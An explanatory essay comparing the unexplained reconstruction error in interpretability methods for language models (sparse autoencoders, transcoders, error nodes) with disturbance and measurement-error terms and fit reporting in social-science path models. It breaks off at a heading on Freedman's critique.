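# Unexplained residuals in mechanistic claims about AI models: what interpretability can learn from error terms in path models

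## What is left over when researchers explain a model's computation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and the connections between them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. In large language models the split is never exact. The interpretable parts add up to approximately the numbers the network computes, and the explanation leaves out the difference. That difference may be harmless, or it may contain part of the mechanism under study.

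### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one place in this computation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

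Each layer has two components. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. A neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the input's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the layer's output. Both components add what they compute to a running total, so that for the MLP

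x_after = x_before + MLP(x_before).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Layers pass information to one another through this sum. The name comes from residual networks, an older design in which each block of layers learns only the difference (the "residual") between its input and the desired output, and adds it to the input. The residual stream is the full signal and should not be confused with the part of an activation that an explanation does not account for.

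### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two concepts, each on (1) or off (0), share a single number h, which equals the first minus the second. If only the first is on, h is 1, and if only the second is on, h is −1, so a later nonlinear unit can read both. The code fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as when both are off. This failure is infrequent when the concepts are rare. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are on in one case in 10,000.

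Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations rather than for neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions up in those proportions. Each learned direction is called a feature. A person or another model labels a feature by looking for what is common to the passages of text on which it is most active. Some authors write "latent" instead of "feature", because it is still a hypothesis that a learned direction matches a concept in the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer "feature" because it better conveys the role these elements play in a computation.

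In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the SAE splits an activation x as follows:

x = x̂ + ε(x), where x̂ = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b.

The vᵢ are the features, the fᵢ(x) are their strengths on this input (most are zero), and b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction residual. Researchers obtain it by subtraction, so the equation holds exactly even for a useless dictionary, and the dictionary's quality can be judged only from ε. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and the residual still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

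An SAE describes what the network represents at one place, but not how an MLP turns its input into its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addressed this with the transcoder, which has the same architecture as an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input, x. Its residual is MLP(x) minus the prediction. Plain, one-layer transcoders are still in use, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

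The gain is that connections between features become simple to compute. Along the direct path through the residual stream, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

(strength of the earlier feature on this input) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With an SAE, the path would run through the MLP's nonlinearity, and both factors would vary with the input. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. But Shi and colleagues point out that the second factor belongs to the transcoder and describes the original model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP. Nobody propagates the approximation error into the connection strengths.

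### Why sparsity leaves a remainder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, can reconstruct any activation exactly. That reconstruction would explain nothing, since those features are no easier to interpret than the coordinates themselves. To get interpretable features, researchers train the SAE to minimise the squared residual plus a penalty on feature activity, and the penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate.

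A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn the right direction and still leave part of an activation unexplained. Suppose the activation is a times a single direction v of length 1, and the SAE has learned v correctly. The original penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of feature strength f, so training minimises (a − f)² + λf. The best f is a − λ/2, which leaves λ/2 in the residual. Newer designs penalise the number of active features instead of their strength, which removes this shrinkage. But activating a feature then lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared residual by more than λ, so weak signals, those with a² below λ in this example, stay in the residual.

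There is also a geometric reason for the residual. If at most 100 features may be active at once in a space of 1,000 dimensions, every possible reconstruction lies on one of a finite number of 100-dimensional flat surfaces. These surfaces take up no volume in the full space, so the reconstruction leaves an error unless the network's activations happen to lie exactly on them. A larger dictionary adds surfaces, some of them closer to the activations. Taken to the limit, as Sharkey and colleagues note, that approach ends with one feature for each data point, which is not an explanation.

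*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a nonlinear part of the error stayed constant as the SAEs grew, with the number of active features held fixed. One proposed reason is that activations contain a dense component, spread over too many directions for any short list of features to capture. Shi and colleagues caution that error curves fitted to a range of dictionary sizes may level off above zero, but this does not prove that every method would leave the same amount of error.

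### The size of a remainder and its effect

The standard measure of size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the average squared residual by the average squared error of a trivial guess that always predicts the mean activation x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖².

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no improvement on the trivial guess.

Researchers measure the effect of the error separately. They run the model on a large body of text and record its loss, a score that rises as the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. They then run it again with x̂ in place of x and calculate how much the loss increased. The increase can be large even with an enormous dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, and the loss rose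 to that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Replacing x with x̂ deletes ε, so it is a kind of ablation, in which the researcher overwrites one component and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation overwrites the component with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on another input. The choice affects reported scores because many benchmarks express the loss increase from this replacement as a share of the increase from ablating the whole activation. Shi and colleagues warn that shares based on zero ablation are not comparable with those based on mean ablation.

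A small residual can affect a model's computation more than a large one, as an invented example with three coordinates shows. Suppose the true activation is x = (3, 1, 2) and the reconstruction is x̂ = (2.8, 1.3, 1.9). The residual is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14. The squared length of x is 14, so 1% is left over. Suppose also that a unit in a later layer fires when the second coordinate exceeds 1.2. That coordinate is 1 in the original model, so the unit does not fire, but it is 1.3 in the reconstruction, so the unit does. A worse reconstruction, (2, 1, 2), leaves over about 7% but does not change whether the unit fires.

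The 1% also depends on measuring the residual against the length of x, whereas FVU measures it against the distance from the mean. If the mean activation were (2.5, 1, 1.5), the squared distance from x to the mean would be 0.5, and the squared length of the same residual would be 28% of that.

Real SAEs show the same gap between FVU and loss increase. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at several places in each of Google's Gemma 3 models. FVU was roughly equal at each place, but the loss increase was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything later layers read, so an error there can disrupt more of the later computation.

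The survey by Shi and colleagues describes two further cases. In the first, 593 of an SAE's features clustered around one direction along which activations varied a great deal, but the model hardly used that direction: resample ablation of it after the first token barely changed the output. In the second, Gurnee and colleagues split the activation vectors for various concepts into a small component, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large component with the rest. Swapping in another concept's small component put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large component. A few percent of the variance therefore accounted for most of the effect, though the result comes from a company's own unreleased models and has no known replication.

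### Mechanistic claims and what they leave out

A mechanistic claim is a statement that a model produces a behaviour through particular internal parts and the connections between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The paper's claim is that features for Dallas first activate features for Texas, which then, together with features for "capital", promote the answer "Austin".

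Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good reasons to believe that the Texas step is real, but they do not show that it is the whole mechanism. The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

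An account like this can leave computation unexplained in two places. The first is the residual at each layer and token, which researchers add to their diagrams as error nodes so that the numbers match the original model on the prompt being studied. Without this correction, errors compound from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with features in place of all its MLPs, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. The second is the linear bypass, a learned linear map that some newer transcoders add between a layer's input and output. Signal in the bypass passes through no feature, so it has no label. Because the bypass is part of the reconstruction, this signal does not appear in the residual either, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can be low even when much of the computation is unlabelled.

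Social scientists know a version of this problem from path models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with an equation behind each variable. Each equation sets its variable equal to a weighted sum of its named causes plus a disturbance, which stands for every cause left out. This has the same form as x = x̂ + ε, and a diagram running from Dallas through Texas to Austin looks much like a path diagram. The two fields also share some tools. Marks and colleagues rank the parts of a network by their indirect effect, a quantity from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which grew partly out of path analysis. But a social scientist cannot observe the disturbance and has to make assumptions about it, usually that it is uncorrelated with the named causes, whereas an interpretability researcher can compute ε exactly for any input, delete it, and run the model again. However, ε and the features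 both depend on the same activation, so there is no general reason to expect them to be unrelated.

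## How do social scientists model what their path models leave out?

The American geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918. A correlation between two variables gives only the combined result of all the connections between them, and Wright wanted to know how much each connection contributed. His method combines measured correlations with a diagram of causes that the researcher draws beforehand. As Wright explained in *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), the coefficients on the diagram's arrows have a direction, unlike correlations.

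Few scientists took notice of path analysis at first. *Wright's path analysis* (2024) attributes this partly to the statistician Karl Pearson's rejection of causation as a scientific concept and partly to the method's unfamiliar formalism. The original users were mainly animal breeders, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan took up the method in the 1960s, and *Otis Dudley Duncan, quantitative sociologist par excellence* (Goodman, 2007) calls him the leader in introducing it to sociology. His 1967 study with Peter Blau became the standard example. The statistician David Freedman called it the most influential early application in the social sciences, but doubted that such models had added much understanding.

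### The structural equation

With two named causes, the structural equation for a variable y is

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ζ.

The b's are path coefficients, and ζ (zeta) is the disturbance. *As Others See Us* (Freedman, 1987) describes the assumption behind such an equation as an imaginary experiment. Values are chosen for the x's, ζ is drawn independently of them, and y is the weighted sum of the x's plus ζ. The researcher sees every variable except ζ. Under that assumption, b₁ is the expected change in y from raising x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed.

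This causal reading fails if ζ changes along with x₁. Social scientists therefore assume exogeneity, usually stated as zero correlation between the disturbance and the named causes. Freedman asks for the stronger condition of full independence and gives an example in which x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y = x². The best-fitting straight line is flat, so the path coefficient is 0. The error, x² − 1/3, is uncorrelated with x, yet x determines it completely. A researcher who checked only the correlation would conclude that x has no effect on y, even though x is y's only cause.

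### Disturbance and measurement error

Many of the quantities that social scientists study, such as ability or alienation, are latent variables, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers measure them through indicators, such as answers to survey questions, and write a measurement equation for each one:

indicator = λη + ε.

Here η (eta) is the latent variable, λ is the strength of its link to the indicator, and ε is the measurement error. A structural equation model combines measurement equations with structural equations that connect the latent variables to one another.

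The two error terms look alike in the algebra, but researchers reduce them in different ways. Asking better questions, or more of them, reduces the effect of ε but leaves ζ unchanged, because alienation would still have causes missing from the model even if it were measured perfectly. Adding those causes to the model would reduce ζ but would not fix a question that respondents misunderstand.

*Structural Equation Modeling*, an online textbook chapter, works through a study of 932 people by Wheaton and colleagues (1977). The model has three latent variables: socioeconomic status in 1966, alienation in 1967 and alienation in 1971. Two indicators measure alienation in each year, one for powerlessness and one for anomie, a feeling of being lost in society. Measurement error makes up 27% to 40% of the variance of these four indicators. The disturbance makes up 68% of the variance of alienation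 in 1967 and 50% in 1971. The 50% reflects only unobserved causes, because the measurement equations already separate out the noise in the questions.

A path model that uses only observed variables has no separate term for measurement error, ε. As the University of Zurich's *Structural Equation Modelling* explains, such a model mixes measurement error with the disturbance and implicitly assumes perfect measurement. Random error in y enlarges the disturbance, while random error in x shrinks the slope of x if x is the only cause. For example, if a fifth of the variance of the measured x is noise, the estimated slope is 80% of its true value.

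When a model has several causes, measurement error can make a path appear where none exists. Suppose that z affects y with a standardised coefficient of 0.4, while x has no effect on y but correlates with z at 0.6. With perfect measurement, regressing y on both gives x a slope of 0. If half the variance of the measured z is noise, the slope of x rises to about 0.15, because x carries some of the information about z that the noisy measure misses. Cole and Preacher (2014) warn that unequal measurement error across a model can change its substantive conclusions, and that the problem grows more serious as models become more complex.

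### Direct effects, indirect effects and the residual path

Path analysts usually standardise their variables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A coefficient of 0.5 then means that increasing the cause by one standard deviation raises the outcome by half a standard deviation.

The coefficient on a single arrow is the direct effect. To find the indirect effect along a chain of arrows, the analyst multiplies their coefficients. In the alienation model, the direct effect of socioeconomic status on alienation in 1971 is −0.207. The effect of status on alienation in 1967 is −0.563, and the effect of 1967 alienation on 1971 alienation is 0.567, so the indirect effect is −0.563 × 0.567 = −0.319. Status therefore affects 1971 alienation more through earlier alienation than directly.

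R² is the share of an outcome's variance for which the named causes jointly account. What remains, 1 − R², is the social scientist's version of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). To draw the disturbance as an arrow like the others, analysts rescale it to a variance of 1 and give it a coefficient of its own, the residual path. If the disturbance is uncorrelated with the named causes, the variances add up:

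1 = R² + (residual path)², so residual path = √(1 − R²).

The residual path coefficient looks large because it is the square root of the unexplained share of the variance. It is 0.71 when the named causes explain half the variance, and still 0.32 when they explain 90%.

### Blau and Duncan's model of occupational attainment

Blau and Duncan, in *The Process of Stratification* (1967), asked how far a man's origins determine his later occupation. Their data came from a survey of American men aged 20 to 64 in March 1962. The model has five variables: the father's education, the father's occupational status, the son's education, and the status of the son's first job and of his occupation in 1962. Blau and Duncan scored occupations from 0 to 96 and education in nine steps. They left open whether the father's education affected his occupation or the reverse, and recorded only that the two correlate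 at 0.516.

The table gives the standardised path coefficients for each outcome, with the R² and residual path that follow from them.

| Outcome | Paths from named causes | R² | Residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son's education | Father's education 0.310; father's occupation 0.279 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| First job | Son's education 0.440; father's occupation 0.224 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Occupation in 1962 | Son's education 0.394; first job 0.281; father's occupation 0.115 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

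To obtain R², one multiplies each path coefficient by the correlation between that cause and the outcome, and adds the products. For occupation in 1962 this gives

0.394 × 0.596 + 0.281 × 0.541 + 0.115 × 0.405 = 0.433.

The model leaves 56.7% of the variance in occupational status unexplained, so the residual path is √0.567, or about 0.75. That is nearly twice the strongest named path, the 0.394 from education.

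The model also splits correlations into parts. The father's occupation correlates with the son's 1962 occupation at 0.405, of which 0.115 is a direct effect. Blau and Duncan call the remaining 0.29 indirect. About 0.21 of that runs from the father's occupation through the son's education and first job. The other 0.08 arises because the father's occupation correlates with the father's education, which has its own effect on the son's schooling. The diagram gives that correlation no causal direction, and Freedman cites earlier criticism that indirect effects calculated this way are therefore not purely causal.

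The first job's correlation with the 1962 occupation is 0.541, and its direct effect is 0.281. The other 0.26 comes from shared causes rather than an effect of the first job, since education and the father's occupation raise the status of both jobs.

Blau and Duncan checked their diagram by comparing the correlations it implied with the observed ones, which they called a minimum test. The diagram has no arrow from the father's education to either of the son's jobs, but it still implies that the father's education correlates at 0.315 with the son's first job (0.332 observed) and at 0.326 with his 1962 occupation (0.322 observed). Modern fit indices elaborate on the same comparison, and diagrams with different arrows can fit the data equally well.

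Blau and Duncan assumed the causal order, and the assumption was not entirely safe. About an eighth of the men reported an age at first job that was unlikely given their level of education. Either they had reported a part-time or holiday job, or they had started work and later returned to school. Blau and Duncan kept education before first job because they had hardly any alternative. The R² for the 1962 occupation could not have revealed a mistake in this order, because reversing the arrow between education and first job leaves the same three causes in that equation, and so the same R².

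### Why correlation matters more than size

In Blau and Duncan's path models, the residual paths stand for unmeasured causes, measurement error, and any departure of the true relationships from the equations' linear, additive form. They called it a "serious misconception" to treat the size of a residual path, such as 0.75, as an index of an explanation's adequacy. They pointed out that the best-known spurious correlations have a high R² but lead to badly wrong causal conclusions. For them, the relevant question is whether the unobserved factors are really uncorrelated with the measured causes.

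The size of a residual path also depends on the population, even when the causal law is the same. Suppose that in two countries y equals x plus a disturbance with a variance of 1. In the first country, x has a variance of 1, so R² is 0.5 and the residual path is 0.71. In the second, x has a variance of 9, so R² is 0.9 and the residual path is 0.32.

An omitted cause does more damage when it is correlated with a variable in the model. Freedman imagines a researcher who finds that each extra year of education goes with 5% more income and concludes that another year of school would raise incomes by 5%. But family background affects both education and income, so the 5% includes part of the effect of family background. The researcher can add family background to the model, but age, sex and ability are still missing.

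A short derivation gives the size of the error. Let all the variables be standardised, and let the true equation be

y = βx + γu + e,

where e is uncorrelated with x and u, and ρ is the correlation between x and u. A researcher who has not measured u regresses y on x alone. With standardised variables, the slope equals the covariance of x and y. The term βx contributes β to that covariance, γu contributes γρ, and e contributes nothing, so

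slope = β + γρ.

The bias is γρ. It disappears if u has no effect on y, or if u is uncorrelated with x.

Now suppose that β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9. Leaving out u gives a slope of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48, which is 60% too high. This error is hard to detect from R², which is 0.230 with x alone and 0.238 with both variables. Measuring u would therefore explain less than an additional 1% of the variance in y, and the residual path would fall only from 0.877 to 0.873. The change is small because the slope on x already includes most of u's contribution to y.

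In y = 0.3x + 0.9u + e, by contrast, u is uncorrelated with x. Here x explains only 9% of the variance and the residual path is 0.95, but the expected slope is still the correct 0.3. A large disturbance makes the estimate less precise, but the standard error is about 0.03 with 1,000 observations and shrinks as the sample grows. In the biased example, the estimate approaches 0.48 instead of the true slope as the sample grows.

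Researchers cannot detect the bias by checking whether x correlates with the regression's residuals. Least squares, the usual fitting method, makes that correlation exactly zero in the data, even when x is correlated with the true disturbance. To defend exogeneity, the assumption that x and the disturbance are uncorrelated, researchers need evidence from outside the equation, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the causes arise.

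Blau and Duncan treated the omission of a variable as harmless if it acts strictly as an intermediate step. If x affects m, and m affects y, a model without m still gives the correct total effect of x on y, provided nothing else links x to y. They expected data on the jobs men held between their first job and 1962 to change that part of the diagram, perhaps radically, but to enrich the model more than refute it.

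They also argued that critics should show how including a particular unmeasured variable would change the paths. Listing such variables is not enough, because the residual already represents their effects. Mothers are a good candidate, and *Blau & Duncan's Status Attainment Path Model*, a set of lecture notes from the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recommends adding them to any current version of the model. If a mother's education correlates with the father's and also affects the son's schooling, part of the 0.310 attributed to the father's education is due to the mother's. Freedman puts more of the burden on the modeller, who should test the assumptions about the disturbances before anyone takes the model seriously.

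### Correlated disturbances

When a model has several equations, their disturbances may also correlate with one another. Data used in UCLA's *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling (SEM) in R with lavaan* provide an example. Across 500 students, reading and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.73. Motivation correlates with reading at 0.53 and with arithmetic at 0.60. If motivation is the only named cause of each, the correlation between the two residuals is

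(0.73 − 0.53 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.53²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.61.

Motivation therefore accounts for less than half of the association between the two scores. The rest might come from a shared cause that the model omits, such as school quality, or from an effect of reading ability on arithmetic. When indicators of a latent variable still correlate after the model accounts for that variable, the usual interpretation, according to Penn State's *Conceptual definitions of latent variables*, is that other latent variables may remain to be found.

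Path diagrams show such a correlation as a curved, double-headed arrow between the disturbances. In the reading example, there is no arrow from one score to the other, and both slopes on motivation can be correct even though the residuals correlate. The correlation is a more serious problem when one of the two variables causes the other. If x affects y, and ability is part of the disturbances of both x and y, then x correlates with the disturbance of y, which violates exogeneity. Blau and Duncan drew no connection between the disturbances of education and occupation, and so assumed that no omitted cause of this kind linked the two.

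Even after adding the curved arrow, the researcher cannot determine the slope from the correlation alone. In the earlier numerical example, the researcher observes only the correlation of 0.48 between x and y. A slope of 0.48 with uncorrelated disturbances reproduces it exactly, but so does a slope of 0.3 with a covariance of 0.18 between x and the disturbance of y. To choose between them, the researcher needs further variables or further assumptions.

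Measurement errors can correlate too. In the alienation study, the errors of the anomie measure in 1967 and 1971 correlate at 0.36. Presumably, some people answer its questions in a characteristic way unrelated to alienation, and do so again four years later. A model that left out this correlation would count part of that habit as stability in alienation itself.

### Residual networks

Measurement models usually assume local independence, meaning that indicators are uncorrelated once the model accounts for the latent variables behind them. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, argue that psychological data often violate this assumption. Fatigue and poor concentration are both indicators of depression, but fatigue can also impair concentration directly. A common health questionnaire asks whether people can walk more than a kilometre and whether they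 can walk a few hundred metres. Anyone who can walk a kilometre can also walk a few hundred metres, whatever their general health.

The data do not contain enough information to let all the measurement errors correlate. Ten indicators have 55 distinct variances and covariances. Estimating ten error variances and 45 error covariances would use all 55, leaving none to estimate the latent variables. Researchers therefore tend to add error correlations one at a time, choosing those that most improve the fit. Epskamp and colleagues object that this procedure is improvised after the fact, and that readers often cannot tell how a published model was developed.

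Their alternative, the residual network model, gives the errors a structure of their own. It keeps the latent variables and connects the errors of the indicators in a network. The weight of each connection is a partial correlation, meaning the correlation between two errors after accounting for all the other errors. In matrix form,

Θ = Δ(I − Ω)⁻¹Δ,

where Θ contains the variances and covariances of the errors, Ω contains the connection weights, I is the identity matrix, and Δ is a diagonal matrix that sets the scale. A zero in Ω means that two errors have no direct connection.

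A few connections can account for many correlations between errors. If three indicators are connected in a row, with a weight of 0.5 between each neighboring pair, the formula gives a correlation of 0.58 between the errors of neighbors and 0.33 between the errors of the first and third, which have no direct connection. Two weights thus produce three correlations. For ten indicators in a row, nine weights would produce all 45.

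Epskamp and colleagues offer two search procedures for finding the network. One adds or removes connections step by step while the fit improves. The other estimates all the weights together, with a penalty that pushes weak ones to zero. Both performed adequately in simulations. The errors remain unobserved, and the method estimates only how they vary together.

The connections have no direction, so a link between fatigue and poor concentration does not show which affects the other, or whether the two questions overlap in meaning. The overall pattern of connections is more informative. Epskamp and colleagues note that if a researcher leaves out a latent variable and models its indicators as a network, every pair of indicators will generally be connected. By the same reasoning, a cluster of errors that all connect to one another suggests a missing common cause, while a few isolated connections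 suggest direct effects or overlapping questions.

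## What must a path model report about its errors, and has that worked?

Readers of a path model rarely see the raw data, so a paper needs to report enough for someone else to check the model. The American Psychological Association (APA) has reporting standards for this, and the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists a checklist for structural equation modelling. Before that checklist, *Reporting Analyses of Covariance Structures* (Boomsma, 2000) called for reporting everything another scientist would need to replicate the analysis. *Principles and Practice in Reporting Structural Equation Analyses* (McDonald and Ho, 2002) compared similar advice with practice in 41 studies, found by searching 13 psychology journals from 1995 to 1997.

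### What authors should disclose

Under the APA standards, authors provide a diagram of each model they fit, or a description from which a reader could draw one. They report every estimated parameter with its standard error, including the variances of the disturbances and measurement errors and any covariances between them. In a standardised model, the disturbance variances show how much the named causes explain. McDonald and Ho suspect that drawing habits affect what authors report, because one common style of diagram leaves no convenient place to write the error variances.

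Authors who let two errors correlate must explain why. McDonald and Ho add that leaving out a correlation needs as much justification, because it means assuming that the two variables share no cause outside the model. They call omitted common causes "the Achilles heel of SEM" (structural equation modeling). Authors who cannot defend every omitted correlation can at least admit that adding variables might radically change their conclusions.

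An error variance also means little until researchers say exactly which latent variable they intend to measure (Hayduk and Littvay, 2012, *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators*). Suppose that general trust affects trust in politicians, which affects trust in the government, which affects the answer to a survey question. Outside influences add a variance of 20 at the first link and 10 at each of the other two, and the answers have a total variance of 100. The error variance is 10 if the researcher wants to measure trust in the government, 20 for trust in politicians, and 40 for general trust.

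The remaining items include the correlations or covariances among the observed variables, overall measures of fit, and information about the residual covariances. Authors also state which models they specified before looking at the data, which parameters they changed afterwards, and why. They discuss equivalent models, which have different arrows but fit the same data equally well.

### Disturbances and residual covariances

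Unlike a disturbance, which belongs to one variable, a residual covariance is the difference between an observed covariance and the one that the whole model implies. In the earlier student data from UCLA, motivation correlated at 0.53 with reading and 0.60 with arithmetic, and the two scores correlated at 0.73. Take a model in which motivation causes both scores and the disturbances are uncorrelated:

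- The disturbance of reading has a variance of 1 − 0.53² = 0.72, and that of arithmetic 1 − 0.60² = 0.64.
- The implied correlation between reading and arithmetic is 0.53 × 0.60 = 0.32, so the residual is 0.73 − 0.32 = 0.41.

If the researcher lets the disturbances correlate, the residual falls to zero, but the disturbance variances stay at 0.72 and 0.64. The model then reproduces every correlation but leaves most of the variation in both scores unexplained. Adding an arrow between reading and arithmetic, in either direction, would also reduce the residual to zero, so these correlations cannot show which change is correct.

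A residual can even be zero when the model includes an arrow for an effect that does not exist. In the trust example, suppose that trust in politicians has a variance of 80 and affects a second survey answer with a slope of 0.5, so the two answers have a covariance of 40. A researcher who wrongly treats trust in the government, with a variance of 90, as the common cause will reproduce that covariance exactly by estimating a slope of 0.44, although the true slope is zero. Hayduk and Littvay note that such a mistake can show up as poor fit once the model contains more variables, because the wrong latent variable must then match their covariances too.

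### Four measures of fit

Researchers use the chi-square test to check whether the residual covariances are larger than sampling error would produce. Its degrees of freedom (df) are the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. The null hypothesis is that the model is exactly right, so a significant result is evidence against the model.

The other common measures grade the approximation. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom, adjusted for sample size N and model size:

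RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (N × df)].

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares that excess with the excess for a baseline model, marked 0, in which all variables are uncorrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical size of the residuals. The statistics package JMP computes it from the standardised differences between the observed covariances and those the model implies (JMP, 2026).

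The University of Zurich course fits a larger model, with nine indicators and three latent variables, to the same 500 students. The criteria below come from the course, except the CFI threshold of 0.90, which was the usual one in the studies McDonald and Ho reviewed.

| Measure | Result | Criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 149.0 on 24 df, p < 0.001 | Not significant | Fails |
| RMSEA | 0.102 | Below 0.08 | Fails |
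| CFI | 0.951 | Above 0.90 | Passes |
| SRMR | 0.041 | Below 0.05 for good fit | Passes |

An author who reported only CFI and SRMR could describe this model as a good fit.

### How cut-offs became pass marks

In 1999 Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler used simulations to recommend cut-offs of about 0.95 for CFI, 0.06 for RMSEA and 0.08 for SRMR. Researchers were already using cut-offs in the studies from 1995 to 1997. Most accepted a CFI above 0.90, and those who relied on RMSEA generally called a value below 0.05 good and one below 0.08 acceptable. Hu and Bentler's numbers were easy to cite as a standard because they were stricter for CFI and were based on simulations.

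McDonald and Ho cite that paper as an example of an attempt to make the decision objective, and they doubt that any criterion can do so. They see no established mathematical or empirical basis for the indices. Different indices can also lead to different decisions, as in the table above, so authors can choose the most flattering one. They do not think simulations settle the matter, since researchers invented the indices because no restrictive model fits real data.

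Their most important objection is that a single number cannot show where a model fails. With nine variables, an SRMR of 0.041 could come from 36 residual correlations of about 0.046 each, or from 35 residuals of zero and one of 0.28. The first pattern suggests a reasonable approximation, and the second suggests a missing arrow or common cause.

### Freeing correlated errors

When a model fits badly, software can suggest changes. A modification index estimates how much chi-square would fall if the researcher estimated a parameter that the model had fixed, usually at zero. The suggested parameter is often a correlation between two errors. McDonald and Ho observe that adding one can change the fit radically while leaving the causal hypothesis as it was, which makes it tempting. In the three-variable example, a sample of 500 gives a chi-square of about 230 on one degree of freedom. Letting the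 disturbances correlate reduces both chi-square and the degrees of freedom to zero, so the researcher can no longer use the data to test the model's fit.

Some suggested repairs reflect only chance. Nine indicators have 36 possible error correlations. Even if all of them are zero in the population, about two will have a modification index above the usual 5% threshold in an average sample. In 1992 Robert MacCallum, Mary Roznowski and Lawrence Necowitz drew repeated samples from two large datasets and modified a model to fit each one. The modifications were often inconsistent from one sample to the next, and the modified models performed erratically on new data. MacCallum and his colleagues recommended that researchers specify several competing models in advance.

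Methodologists disagree about whether to forbid adding disturbance covariances to improve fit. Boomsma advised against it. McDonald and Ho would allow a few, provided that researchers name a plausible omitted cause, plan to measure it, and publish the history of their decisions. That history is the hardest disclosure to enforce, since a final model looks the same whether it was planned or reached after 20 attempts. According to the University of Zurich course, researchers too often adjust models until the fit is "good" without reporting the adjustments.

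### May researchers set aside a failed chi-square test?

Defenders of approximate fit start from the premise, which McDonald and Ho share, that every structural equation model simplifies reality. For a given set of residuals, chi-square is proportional to sample size, so the test will reject any simplification, however harmless, if the sample is large enough. In the Zurich example, the same residuals from 100 students would give a chi-square of about 30 on 24 degrees of freedom, which is below the 5% threshold of 36.4, so the model would pass.

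Their opponents reply that a significant result is evidence of a mistake somewhere in the model, and that researchers should look for it before interpreting the arrows. The dispute peaked in 2007 in a special issue of *Personality and Individual Differences*. Paul Barrett called on authors to report the chi-square test and respect its result. Leslie Hayduk and colleagues, and Cameron McIntosh, wanted him to demand more, and more precisely, while Roger Millsap, Stanley Mulaik and James Steiger objected to his demand. Hayduk and Littvay later wrote that the disarray among the objectors showed that careful testing was the new norm. But Hayduk was a party to the dispute, and he complained again in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that the factor-analytic tradition had entrenched a disregard for testing.

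Hayduk's side has the better argument about what to do when a model fails the test, because a small average misfit can come from one serious error. But passing the test is weak evidence that a model is correct. The biased slope of 0.48 in the earlier omitted-variable example reproduces its correlation perfectly, and a small sample may lack the power to detect a fault. The APA standards, which do not settle this dispute, let authors interpret fit indices if they justify the criteria, but also require them to report residuals for the models they keep.

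### Freedman's critique and the replies

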